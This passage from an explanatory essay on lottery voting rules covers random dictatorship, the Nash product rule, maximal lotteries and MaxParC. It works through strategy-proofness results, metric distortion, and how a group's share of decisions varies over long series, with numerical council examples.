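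Even then, the guarantee protects only against members who act alone. A Red who cares mostly about the hall and a Blue who cares mostly about the road could each agree to vote the other's way on the question they care less about. Each trade shifts the probabilities on each question by one percentage point, and both members gain. A secret ballot makes such deals hard to enforce.

### Strength of preference

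In Gibbard's model voters report only the order of their preferences. The economist Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that letting them also report how much they prefer one option to another doesn't make a better rule possible. His paper was never published, but *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The result assumes that each voter has a single favourite and reports a utility between 0 and 1 for every option. With three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that always enact a unanimous first choice are random dictatorships, so the reported strengths have no effect. If they did, some voter would sometimes gain by exaggerating.

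Dutta and colleagues found that strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorship exist if voters cannot register differences in utility below some minimum size. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, the probabilities these rules assign approach those of a random dictatorship wherever they converge.

Lederer similarly requires honesty to be the best strategy only for voters with certain strengths of preference. In one of his rules, an option wins outright if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise a randomly drawn ballot decides. Suppose there are 100 voters and *k* is 5, so an option needs 95 first choices to win outright. 94 voters rank X first, five rank Z first, and the last voter prefers W, then X, then Z. If she votes honestly, W has a 1 percent chance of winning, X 94 percent and Z 5 percent. If she ranks X first instead, X wins for certain, so she gives up a 1 percent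 chance of W to avoid a 5 percent chance of Z. Honesty is therefore best for her only if her preference for W over X is at least five times as strong as her preference for X over Z. Lederer shows that the rule is strategy-proof in general for voters who meet the same condition with *k* in place of five.

Few voters are likely to feel that strongly about their favourite when *k* is large. The rule also gives no chance to the favourite of any group of *k* or fewer voters facing a united majority, which is the grievance that random draws are meant to address. At the other extreme, Lederer considers rules that never pick dominated options and must be safe from manipulation by voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two. He shows that no such rule can guarantee an option a chance much higher than its share of first choices.

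### Voters with ties

Drawing a ballot works only if the ballot names one favourite, so a voter who likes two plans equally creates a problem. Gibbard's main theorem also does not hold once ballots may contain ties. His counterexample has a fixed dictator and a "prime henchman" who breaks the dictator's ties. Nobody can gain by lying, but since two people's ballots can matter, the scheme is not a mixture of unilateral and duple ones. He still thought the theorem remained a strong result, because any strategy-proof rule must behave like such a mixture whenever nobody reports a tie.

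When the drawn voter has tied favourites, the usual solution is *random serial dictatorship*. An official draws the voters in random order, and each in turn narrows the remaining options to the ones she likes best. This is strategy-proof and never picks an option when another would suit some voters better and none worse. Tossing a coin between the tied favourites lacks the second property, because it may pick a plan that every other voter likes less than another of the favourites.

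It can still waste chances, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, show with four voters and four options:

- Voter 1 likes A and C equally, then B, then D.
- Voter 2 likes B and D equally, then A, then C.
- Voter 3 ranks them A, D, B, C.
- Voter 4 ranks them B, C, A, D.

If voter 1 comes first and voter 4 second, voter 1 keeps A and C, and voter 4 picks C. This has a 1 in 12 chance, as does voter 2 coming first and voter 3 second, in which case D wins. A and B each win 5 times in 12. All four voters would prefer an even chance between A and B to this lottery, however strong their preferences are. Voter 1, for example, would still get A or C half the time but would no longer risk getting D.

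Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no rule that matches random dictatorship when everyone has a clear favourite can treat voters alike, treat options alike, avoid such waste and be strategy-proof all at once. This holds even if strategy-proofness rules out only lies that would benefit the voter whatever the strength of their preferences. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) gives a computer-aided proof of a more general impossibility, which directly implies this one.

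In practice, a council can choose between random serial dictatorship and a ballot that makes everyone name one favourite. The ballot is simpler, and a voter has to choose arbitrarily only when she has no single favourite. But she may then unknowingly pick the plan that others like less, so random serial dictatorship is worth the added complexity when many members are likely to be indifferent.

### How much is gained by relaxing the conditions

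A group might accept a small chance of choosing a dominated option in exchange for a better rule. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, calculate how far this would let the group move away from random dictatorship. If there are *m* options and the group tolerates a chance of up to β, below 1/*m*, for any dominated one, every strategy-proof scheme that respects this limit must be a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least 1 − *m*β. With four options, that weight is at least 80 percent for a limit of 5 percent, and at least 96 percent for a limit of 1 percent. A strategy-proof scheme with no random dictatorship in it will, for some set of ballots, give a dominated option a chance of at least 1/*m*, the same as picking an option uniformly at random.

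The group might instead want to favour a Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship may give such an option no chance, since it may be nobody's first choice. Brandt and colleagues show that no strategy-proof scheme can guarantee it a chance above 2/*m*, which is 50 percent with four options and 20 percent with ten. Among schemes that treat voters alike and options alike, only a majority vote between two randomly drawn options reaches that limit. But with four options, this rule can give a dominated option up to a one in three chance, as it does when everyone ranks the same option second. Tossing a coin between this rule and random dictatorship halves both figures, to 25 percent and one in six. Brandt and colleagues prove that, among strategy-proof schemes, mixtures of these two rules give the best trade-off between favouring a Condorcet winner and avoiding dominated options.

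Relaxing strategy-proofness itself gains more. Gibbard counts a lie as successful if it would help the voter under at least one set of preference strengths that fits her ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count it only if it would help under every such set. When voters' rankings have no ties, a large family of rules meets this weaker standard, including some that always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one and others that never choose a dominated option.

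One rule in the family gives each option a chance proportional to the square of its first-choice votes. With 100 voters split as in the example above, A, B and C would have chances of about 46, 36 and 18 percent. If one of C's supporters switched to A, C would lose 1.6 percentage points, A would gain 1.9, and B, her last choice, would lose 0.3. She would benefit if she liked A nearly as much as C, but not if she cared only about C. The weaker standard therefore doesn't count the switch as a violation, although a real voter would know how much she liked each option and could be tempted to switch. The rule also favours large groups. In the Red and Blue council, it would raise Red's chance on each question from 60 percent to 69 and cut Blue's from 40 to 31.

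## Lottery rules that leave room for compromise

Under random dictatorship, a council draws one ballot at random and enacts its first choice, so it can never choose a plan that everyone ranks second. Suppose 50 members want plan A and 50 want plan B. Each member values her favourite at 1, the other camp's plan at 0, and a third plan, C, at 0.9. The draw gives A and B an even chance and C none, so each member's expected value is 0.5. If the council enacted C, every member would get 0.9.

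An agreement to write C on every ballot would not hold, because each member would gain by secretly writing her favourite. By Gibbard's theorem, any rule that treats voters alike and gives C a chance of winning must either let some voters gain by lying or sometimes choose a dominated option. The main alternatives differ in how much a voter can gain by lying and in whether minorities keep their shares.

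### The Nash product rule

Voters could tick every option they find acceptable instead of naming one. With such approval ballots, economists usually take a voter's utility to be her chance of getting an option she ticked. The *Nash product rule* chooses the lottery that makes the product of all voters' utilities as large as possible. This is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms,

ln *u*₁ + ln *u*₂ + … + ln *u*ₙ,

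where *u*ᵢ is the total probability of the options that voter *i* approves.

If 60 Reds approve only A, 40 Blues approve only B, and A has probability *p*, the sum is 60 ln *p* + 40 ln(1 − *p*). It peaks where 60/*p* = 40/(1 − *p*), which gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent. Maximizing the sum of the utilities themselves would make A certain. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as a utility approaches zero, so the rule always gives every voter some chance of an outcome they approve. In the compromise example, everyone approves C as well as their favourite, so enacting C for certain gives every voter a utility of 1, the maximum.

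The rule also protects groups whose members cast different ballots. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, show that if all members of a group approve the same option, their average utility is at least the group's share of the voters. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, note that among rules that maximize a sum of some function of voters' utilities, only the one that uses the logarithm always gives the options a group approves a combined chance at least equal to the group's share of the voters.

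Approval ballots don't distinguish a rating of 0.9 from a rating of 1. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, therefore study a version that uses ratings, which they call the Nash Lottery. It also picks C for certain in the example. More generally, with two camps and one compromise, C is certain to win if each camp rates it at least as high as the camp's own share of the voters. A Red camp of 60 percent, for example, has to rate C at 0.6 or more. A Red voter's expected rating from drawing a ballot at random is also 0.6, so the rule picks the compromise when neither camp would prefer the draw.

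Voters can gain by lying under both versions. Suppose one voter approves only P, a second approves P and Q, a third approves Q and R, and a fourth approves only R. The approval version gives P and R a 50 percent chance each, so the second voter is satisfied half the time. If she ticks only Q, the chances become 25 percent for P and 37.5 percent each for Q and R, and she is satisfied 62.5 percent of the time. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that a lie can at most double a voter's utility under this rule, and that no rule with the same guarantee for groups has a lower limit. In their simulations, some voter could gain by lying in almost every case, but never by much.

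That limit applies to one voter acting alone, and a united camp can do more damage under the ratings version. If A's 50 supporters all rate C at 0.2 instead of 0.9 while B's supporters stay honest, A gets a 37.5 percent chance and C 62.5 percent. This raises the expected value for A's supporters from 0.90 to 0.94 and lowers it for B's supporters to 0.56. B's supporters could lower their own ratings of C in defence. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that C can still win for certain when every camp does this, but they have not proved it.

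The Nash Lottery can also give strange results when voters are honest. Heitzig and Simmons give an example in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. The first of two voters rates three options 6, 0 and 2, and the second rates them 0, 12 and 9. If the first voter raises her 6 to 12, the second option's chance rises from zero to 50 percent, even though she rates it at zero. Nobody knows how to calculate the result by hand, so the losers of a draw would have to trust software for an explanation of the odds.

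### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is the best way to randomize in a game where two players each name an option, a randomly chosen voter picks the one she prefers, and the player who named it wins. A player who uses the lottery wins at least half the time, whatever the opponent does. When one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the best strategy is to always name it, so the lottery puts all its probability there.

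In the Red and Blue council, Red's answer beats Blue's by 60 to 40 on every question. The maximal lottery therefore always picks Red's answer, as majority rule would, and Blue's group share is zero.

When no option beats all the others, the rule uses chance. Among the four plans from the previous section, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, while D loses to all three. The maximal lottery gives A 50 percent, B 20 and C 30. B has more first-choice supporters than C but a smaller chance, because the lottery depends on the margins between pairs of plans, not on how many people rank each plan first.

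A maximal lottery selects a compromise only if no camp has a majority. If three camps of 40, 35 and 25 percent all rank C second, C beats each camp's favourite and is certain to win. With the two equal camps of the opening example, every pair of plans ties, so any lottery over the three plans is maximal, including a coin toss between A and B. If one member moves from B's camp to A's, A wins every comparison by 51 to 49. The rule then selects A, although C is worth nearly as much to A's supporters and far more to everyone else.

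### Approving a compromise on condition

Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, introduced what is now called the *conditional utilitarian rule*, which is closer to drawing a random ballot. Voters tick every option they approve, one ballot is drawn, and the option on it with the most ticks overall wins. If everyone ticks C, it wins whichever ballot is drawn. The rule is strategy-proof for voters who are equally happy with everything they tick. But a member who likes A slightly more than C gains by leaving C unticked. The other 99 ballots would still select C, but hers would now select A, which breaks the agreement as before.

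Heitzig and colleagues address this with Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC, which lets voters make their approval conditional on other people's. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that she approves the option if fewer than 30 percent of voters do not. A rating of 100 is unconditional approval and 0 is a refusal. The count has three steps:

1. For each option, sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest.
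2. Find the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all later ones approve the option.
3. Draw one ballot and enact the option with the most approvals among those it approves.

Suppose every member rates her favourite 100, C at 1 and the other plan 0. The lowest ballot for C has no ballots before it, and its rating of 1 exceeds 0 percent, so all 100 members approve C and it wins for certain. If one of A's supporters cuts her rating of C to 0, every other ballot has at least 1 percent of ballots before it. A rating of 1 does not exceed that, so nobody approves C. The council returns to an even chance between A and B, and that supporter's expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

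The method can also find a compromise that suits only some factions. Suppose 55 members want W, 25 want X and 20 want Y, and the supporters of W and X like plan Z almost as much as their favorites. Majority rule enacts W. If the supporters of W and X all rate Z at 21, just above the 20 percent of members who will never approve it, MaxParC gives Z an 80 percent chance and Y a 20 percent chance. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, if factions value the compromise highly enough, no faction or group of factions can gain by departing from such an arrangement.

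The proof doesn't show that voters will find the arrangement. If everyone rates C at 0, no single member can rescue it. If everyone rates it at 1, one careless or stubborn member can make the plan fail. The council could agree on 11 instead, so that the plan withstands up to ten refusals. But then one member can refuse, give her own ballot to her favourite and still count on the rest to support C.

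Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost three million decisions to compare their two methods with eight others. On a scale from 0 percent for a voter's least preferred option to 100 percent for her favourite, satisfaction averaged about 67 percent under the best majority methods, 61 percent under each of the two new methods and 57 percent under a randomly drawn ballot. MaxParC relied less on luck than the Nash Lottery, giving its most likely option a 69 percent chance on average, compared with 56 percent. The results depended on the assumed preferences. In one model, which placed voters and options at points in a policy space, majority methods often selected a central option that most voters preferred to any lottery.

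They also conclude that the average voter loses little when decisions are made more fairly. Their comparison is with range voting, which enacts the option with the highest total rating. In over 75 percent of the simulated decisions, the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average voter's loss from switching to MaxParC. This comparison may make the switch look better than it is, because MaxParC does not necessarily close the whole gap.

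In a related online experiment, 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money. They used plurality voting for eight rounds and MaxParC for another eight, then chose a method for the last two. Only 32 percent chose MaxParC, although Heitzig and colleagues calculated that 44.8 percent would have done so out of self-interest. People whose interests usually matched the majority's were more likely to choose plurality. Computer players filled empty places in about half of the rounds, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real groups would respond to MaxParC. It does suggest that the Reds in a council would be reluctant to adopt the method.

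### Three aims that conflict

With approval ballots, a rule is *efficient* if no other lottery would give some voter a better chance of an option they approve without giving another voter a worse one. It is *strategy-proof* if voters can't gain by lying about which options they approve. Enacting the option with the most approvals is efficient and strategy-proof, but it may leave a minority with no chance of an option they approve. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategy-proof and protects minorities, but it can be inefficient. The Nash product rule is efficient and protects minorities, but it is not strategy-proof.

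Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, found that with at least five voters and 17 options, no rule that treats voters alike and options alike can be efficient and strategy-proof while giving each of *n* voters at least a 1/*n* chance of an approved option. They suspected that such a rule could not even guarantee each voter *some* chance. Brandl and colleagues proved this in 2021 for six or more voters and four or more options, without requiring equal treatment of voters or options. Their computer-generated proof uses 386 sets of ballots.

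If the rule does treat voters and options alike, five voters are enough for a short proof. Suppose they are choosing a day for a meeting:

- Voter 1 can come on Monday.
- Voter 2 can come on Monday or Wednesday.
- Voter 3 can come on Monday or Thursday.
- Voter 4 can come on Tuesday or Wednesday.
- Voter 5 can come on Monday or Tuesday.

Swapping Tuesday and Wednesday would only make voters 2 and 5 trade places, so the lottery must give both days the same chance. Voter 4 needs some chance of attending, so that chance is above zero. Voter 5 will therefore sometimes miss a Wednesday meeting.

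Suppose voter 5 claims instead that she can come on Tuesday or Thursday. Wednesday and Thursday are now interchangeable, so they must have equal chances. If those chances were above zero, moving Wednesday's to Monday and Thursday's to Tuesday would help voter 1 and, going by the ballots, hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore choose Monday or Tuesday. Voter 5 can really attend on both days, so she gains by lying.

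The same ballots show that the conditional utilitarian rule is inefficient. If voter 5's second ballot had reflected their true preferences, the rule would give Monday 60 percent, Tuesday 20, and Wednesday and Thursday 10 each. Giving Monday 70 percent and Tuesday 30 would raise voter 1's chance by ten points and leave everyone else's unchanged.

Shortening the list of options can remove the conflict between proportional protection, efficiency and strategy-proofness. Duddy found that a strong form of proportional protection is compatible with the other two when there are at most three options or at most four voters. Aziz and colleagues show that the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient in those cases, and also when the options lie along a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. But these results assume that voters are indifferent among the options they approve, so a member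 who prefers A to C may still withhold her approval from C.

### How far a rule can miss the best option

Another way to compare rules is to place voters and options at points in space, like homes and possible sites for a clinic, and treat closer options as better for each voter. The rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options. Its *distortion* is the worst possible ratio between voters' expected average distance from the chosen option and their average distance from the best option.

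For random dictatorship with *n* voters, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) gives this ratio as 3 − 2/*n*. Suppose 99 of 100 voters live at one site and the last lives a kilometre away, exactly halfway to a second site, which she ranks first. Total travel is 1 kilometre if the first site is chosen and 199 if the second is. Drawing a ballot at random gives an average total of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98 kilometres. Any other rule that works from rankings and gives each camp exactly its proportional share of the probability would give the same average here, so no such rule can have a better worst case. Average travel per person rises only from 10 metres to about 30, though.

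Majority rule does perfectly in that case but badly in others. If 49 people live at the first site and 51 live about halfway between the two and slightly prefer the second, the total distance to the majority's choice is about 149 kilometres, compared with 51 to the first site, a ratio of 2.9. No rule that avoids chance can guarantee a ratio below 3. Maximal lotteries also have a distortion of 3, which *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) describes as the best possible for rules that use only pairwise comparisons.

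Researchers got distortion below 3 by combining rules that fail in different cases. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) reached 2.753 by mixing maximal lotteries with another rule. In 2026 the bound fell to 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) then lowered it to 2.1441. In September 2026, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues) lowered it to 2.1248. No rule based on rankings can get below about 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains.

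Cai and colleagues use a family of rules that runs from maximal lotteries to random dictatorship. One rule in between has a distortion of 7/3. It chooses a lottery that meets a condition on what happens when three options are drawn from it, with repeats allowed, and a random voter picks her favourite of the three. Each option's chance of being picked must equal its chance in the lottery. In the Red and Blue council, this rule gives Red an 80 percent chance. A Red voter picks Red's answer unless all three draws are Blue's, and a Blue voter picks it only if all three are Red's, so Red's answer is picked with probability 0.6 × 0.992 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.8. Blue's 20 percent chance is half its proportional share, and a minority of a third or less would get no chance.

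Averages also don't show how bad a single draw can be. In the clinic example, random dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of choosing a site with 199 times the total distance of the best one. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that any option a maximal lottery can choose has at most about 8.1 times the total distance of the best option.

None of these bounds covers the compromise example, because the spatial assumption doesn't allow A's supporters to love C and hate B. If A's and B's supporters are all at a distance of 0.1 from C, and B's supporters are at B itself, then A's supporters can be at most 0.2 from B. Measured as the shortfall from a value of 1, the average cost in the example is 0.5 under random dictatorship and 0.1 under C, a ratio of 5. Without the spatial assumption, the guarantees are much weaker. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness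 in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) shows that when each voter's utilities add up to 1 and the rule sees only rankings, even the best lottery's worst-case shortfall grows with the square root of the number of options.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The table applies each rule to a council of 60 Reds and 40 Blues, first with only each group's favourite plan as options, and then with an added compromise, C, worth 0.9 to everyone.

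| Rule | Two plans only | With compromise C | Can refusing to support C pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot | 60/40 | 60/40, C never wins | C has no chance in any case |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60/40 | C, if everyone ticks it | Yes, even for one member |
| Nash product, with ratings | 60/40 | C | Yes, especially for a united camp |
| MaxParC | 60/40 | C, if everyone rates it above 0 | No, if support depends on everyone's |
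| Maximal lottery | Red's plan | Red's plan | Red's plan wins in any case |

On yes-or-no questions, every rule here except the maximal lottery is equivalent to drawing a ballot at random, so the more complicated of these rules can help a council only if there is a third option. Drawing a ballot is also the best choice where members distrust each other or the people counting, because anyone can check it and no one can gain by lying.

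The Nash product rule is a good choice when compromises are common, members vote independently, and they accept a result they cannot check by hand. MaxParC is better for a council of organised factions, because it lets each faction make its support for a compromise conditional on support from the others. The conditional utilitarian rule is simpler, and it suits choices from a short list, such as meeting times, when members care little which acceptable option wins. Maximal lotteries are for groups that want majority rule to give a sensible answer when majorities contradict each other, but they do not protect a lasting minority from a united majority.

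## How many decisions it takes for the shares to even out

If the council draws one ballot for each of its 50 questions, Blue wins 20 on average. But the council decides the 50 questions only once, and Blue might win 14 or 25. How far a group's share is likely to stray from its average depends mostly on the number of draws.

### The spread of a group's share

Suppose a group has a probability *p* of winning each question, and the draws are independent, so that no result changes the odds of another. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average score on one question is then *p*. A win is 1 − *p* above that average and a loss is *p* below it. The *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

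*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of wins in *n* questions has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures how far the result typically falls from the average. Dividing by *n* gives the standard deviation of the group's share:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Blue, with *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, or 3.5 wins. Results fall within two standard deviations of the average about 95 percent of the time, so a properly run lottery could easily leave Blue with as few as 13 wins (26 percent) or as many as 27 (54 percent).

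Because *n* is under a square root, halving the spread takes four times as many decisions. Blue needs about 370 decisions for a 95 percent chance that its share is within 5 percentage points of 40 percent, and about 9,200 for the same chance of being within 1 point. At 50 decisions a year, 370 decisions take more than seven years and 9,200 take 184 years.

Some groups do decide that many questions. In *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting*, Gafni and Golan (2024) discuss organisations that manage shared assets through software on a blockchain, where a few dozen or a few hundred voters typically decide a few thousand proposals over time. They also imagine 100 representatives who split 51 to 49 along the same line on thousands of decisions. With random draws over 2,000 decisions, the 49 would win 980 on average, and usually between 936 and 1,024. They would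 have an 18 percent chance of winning more often than the majority.

The more separate draws a lottery uses, the closer a group's actual share is likely to be to its expected share. Gafni and Golan compare rules against a "random dictator share", the number of decisions a voter could expect to win if one randomly chosen voter decided everything. For a Blue councillor that is 20 out of 50, the same as with 50 separate draws, but a single draw would give her all 50 or none. If each draw settled five questions, the council would make only ten draws, and the standard deviation of Blue's share would rise from 7 percentage points to 15.

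### Shares converge but counts do not

In the long run, luck evens out in Blue's share of the decisions, but not in the number of decisions it wins.

| Decisions | Blue's average wins | Usual range of wins (about 95%) | Usual range of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 to 7 | 10% to 70% |
| 50 | 20 | 13 to 27 | 26% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | 66 to 94 | 33% to 47% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 370 to 430 | 37% to 43% |
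| 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,904 to 4,096 | 39% to 41% |

As the series grows from 50 decisions to 10,000, the usual shortfall or surplus grows from at most 7 wins to at most 96. It grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so it shrinks as a percentage of that number.

A lecture from UC Santa Cruz's *Coin tosses* (2017) uses the example of drawing tickets, with replacement, from a box of three red and seven blue. The chance that the number of red tickets falls within two of the expected number drops from 92 percent in ten draws, where three are expected, to 14 percent in 1,000 draws, where 300 are expected. But the chance that red makes up between 20 and 40 percent of the draws rises from about 70 percent to more than 99 percent.

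The mathematician John Kerrich saw the same pattern when he tossed a coin 10,000 times while interned in Denmark during the Second World War. According to the essay *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs*, he had 44 heads after 100 tosses, six short of half. After 10,000 tosses he had 5,067 heads, 67 more than half, but the share of heads had moved from 44% to 50.67%.

Later draws don't make up for a group's earlier bad luck. Suppose Blue wins only 14 of the first 50 questions and can expect to win 20 of the next 50. Its share would rise from 28 percent to 34 percent, but it would still be six wins short of 40. After 1,000 questions, its expected share would be 39.4 percent, which is still six wins short of 400. Whether the council owes Blue anything for those six decisions is a separate question, but it should not promise that the lottery will make them up.

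This also affects how to read simulations of lottery voting. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) tested rules that take past results into account, and included random serial dictatorship for comparison. Each simulated series had 20 decisions and 20 voters, split into camps of 14 and 6. A voter's *quota* was the exact number of decisions their support entitled them to, and one test counted how many voters had won at least their quota, rounded down, at each point in the series. Random serial dictatorship did worse than most of the other rules, and Lackner suggests that the series may have been too short for it.

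A longer series would shrink the shortfalls as percentages but would not help much on this test. Blue has a 55 percent chance of winning at least 20 questions out of 50 and a 52 percent chance of winning at least 200 out of 500. The chance keeps falling towards one half, because a fair draw leaves a group below its average about as often as above it. Lackner also reports weak results for random serial dictatorship in almost all of his other simulations, some of which used longer series.

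He also notes that random serial dictatorship doesn't limit how long a losing run can last. In the council, Blue has about a one in ten chance of losing ten questions in a row at some point during the 50. During such a run, a Blue councillor may find it hard to tell the lottery from majority rule.

### Small groups wait longest

A group with 5 percent support wins one decision in 20 on average, but it has a 36 percent chance of winning none of 20 (0.95 to the power of 20). It needs 59 decisions for a 95 percent chance of winning at least one, while Blue needs only six. As a rough guide, the number of decisions a small group needs is about three divided by its share of the ballots, so a group with 1 percent support needs about 300.

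In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar describes a party with 5 percent support that gets 100 draws in a one-day election, and puts its chance of being shut out of two successive legislatures at almost zero. A council that decided 20 questions a year by lottery would need five years to give a small group 100 draws.

A gap measured in percentage points can hide how much a small group has lost. If a 5 percent group wins nothing and Blue wins 35 percent of the decisions, both are five points short of their proportional shares, but Blue has lost an eighth of its expected wins and the small group has lost all of them. Measuring the gap relative to each group's expected wins is more informative. To have a 95 percent chance of coming within 25 percent of its expected number of wins, Blue needs about 92 decisions and the small group needs about 1,170.

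### When some questions matter more than others

So far every question has counted equally, but groups care more about some questions than others. Let *s* be the importance, or stake, that a group attaches to a question. The group's share of the total stake is the sum of the stakes on the questions it wins, divided by the sum of all the stakes. A question with twice the stake contributes four times the variance, so the variance of this share is

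*p*(1 − *p*) × Σ*s*² / (Σ*s*)².

With equal stakes, the variance was *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The two expressions match if *n* is replaced by

(Σ*s*)² / Σ*s*²,

which is the *effective number* of decisions. It says how many equally important decisions would leave as much to luck as the actual series does.

Survey statisticians use this formula, which comes from Leslie Kish, to calculate how much precision they lose by weighting some respondents more than others. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys, proves it for uncorrelated observations with equal variances and weights fixed in advance. For a council, this means the draws must be independent, the group must have the same chance on each question, and the results must not change how much the questions matter. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying every weight by the same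 number leaves the effective sample size unchanged, so a council needs to estimate only the questions' relative importance.

Suppose ten of the 50 questions matter five times as much to Blue as the other 40. The stakes add up to 90 and their squares to 290, so the effective number of questions is 8,100/290, or about 28. The standard deviation of Blue's share rises from 7 percentage points to 9.

Shares even out more slowly when one question is very important. If the road past Blue's houses matters as much to Blue as 50 ordinary questions, and the other 49 questions are ordinary, the stakes add up to 99 and their squares to 2,549. The effective number of equal decisions is then only about 3.8, and the standard deviation is 25 points. If Blue loses the decision on the road, it can expect only about 20 percent of the total stake, and even winning all the other questions would give it slightly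 less than half. The council would have to settle 326 ordinary questions alongside the road, instead of 49, to bring the effective number back up to 50.

The effective number of decisions can differ between groups. If Red thinks the road is an ordinary question, the series counts as 50 decisions for Red and fewer than four for Blue. A planner who assigns one set of stakes to the whole council will miss this difference. The formula also doesn't help with a decision that ends the series, such as a vote to abolish the lottery, because there are no later draws to even out the shares.

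### Changing groups and partial lives

If Blue's support changes during a long series of decisions, its expected number of wins is the sum of its chances on each question. Suppose Blue's share of the council falls steadily from 40 percent to 20 percent over 50 questions. Blue can expect about 15 wins. An auditor who kept using the original 40 percent would expect 20 wins and attribute the difference to bad luck, when it came from Blue's loss of support.

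Such changes hardly affect the spread. If the probability differs from question to question, the variance of the number of wins is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the questions. For a given average probability, this sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Amar's article makes the same point about districts, where a party's number of seats varies most if each district has the same mix of voters as the whole country. If Blue grew steadily from 30 percent to 50, it would still expect 20 wins, with a standard deviation of about 3.4.

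A more serious difficulty is that an unlucky start can drive members out and so worsen their group's later odds. Gafni and Golan warn that outvoted members of blockchain organisations may leave in anger, as some already have, which concentrates power in the majority. If ten of the 40 Blues quit the council after a long losing run, the remaining 30 would be a third of the 90 members, and their chance of winning each question would fall from 40 percent to 33.

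People also join late and leave early. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies fair rules for a series of votes by an unchanging set of voters, such as a university department hiring new faculty each year. But a department replaces most of its voters over a few decades. If it draws one ballot at random to decide each yearly hire, and 40 percent of its members always prefer theorists, the theorists' supporters can expect 20 hires over 50 years. A supporter who stays for ten years, however, has about a 5 percent chance of seeing her side win once or not at all. Over five consecutive decades, the chance that her side wins at most once in at least one of them is 21 percent.

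Lackner notes that any rule that keeps a record of past wins must specify how much weight to give people who arrive late or sit out some votes. Independent draws need no such provision because they ignore past results, so a new councillor has the same chance as everyone else from her first day. For the same reason, they cannot make up for the bad luck of a councillor who is about to leave.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes a repeated random dictatorship in which people take turns, and concludes that "in the long run" everybody gets to choose. With independent draws, this can take a very long time. A member of the 100-person council has only a 39 percent chance that her ballot will come up at least once in 50 draws. It would take an average of 519 draws for every member's ballot to come up, or more than ten years at 50 draws a year. In a city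 of 100,000 voters, it would take about 1.2 million draws. It is therefore better to judge the rule by each group's share of the decisions than by whether every individual has had a turn.

### Estimating the risk before adopting the rule

Before committing to a lottery, a council can use its voting records and a spreadsheet to estimate the chance that a group will fall badly short of its share.

1. Count how many questions in a typical year divided the groups along the usual lines. Leave out unanimous votes and any questions that the lottery will not cover.
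2. Choose a period that matters to an actual member, such as one term of office, and multiply to get the number of questions in that period. If one draw will settle several questions, count it once.
3. Estimate each group's share of the ballots that members will cast, with a low and a high figure if turnout or membership varies.
4. Decide what "badly short" means, for example half of the expected wins or fewer.
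5. Calculate the probability of that result. For equal stakes and a constant *p*, this is the binomial probability of winning *k* questions or fewer out of *n*, which any spreadsheet can compute. Otherwise, simulate the series several thousand times, using the group's own stakes and its expected size at each question.

The table gives the chance that a group wins half of its expected number of decisions or fewer.

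| Group's size | 20 decisions | 50 decisions | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.2% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 39% | 11% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 12% | 6% |

At 20 decisions, the 10 percent group looks slightly worse off than the 5 percent group only because wins come in whole numbers. The 10 percent group expects two wins and falls badly short if it gets one or none, while the 5 percent group expects one win and falls badly short only if it gets none.

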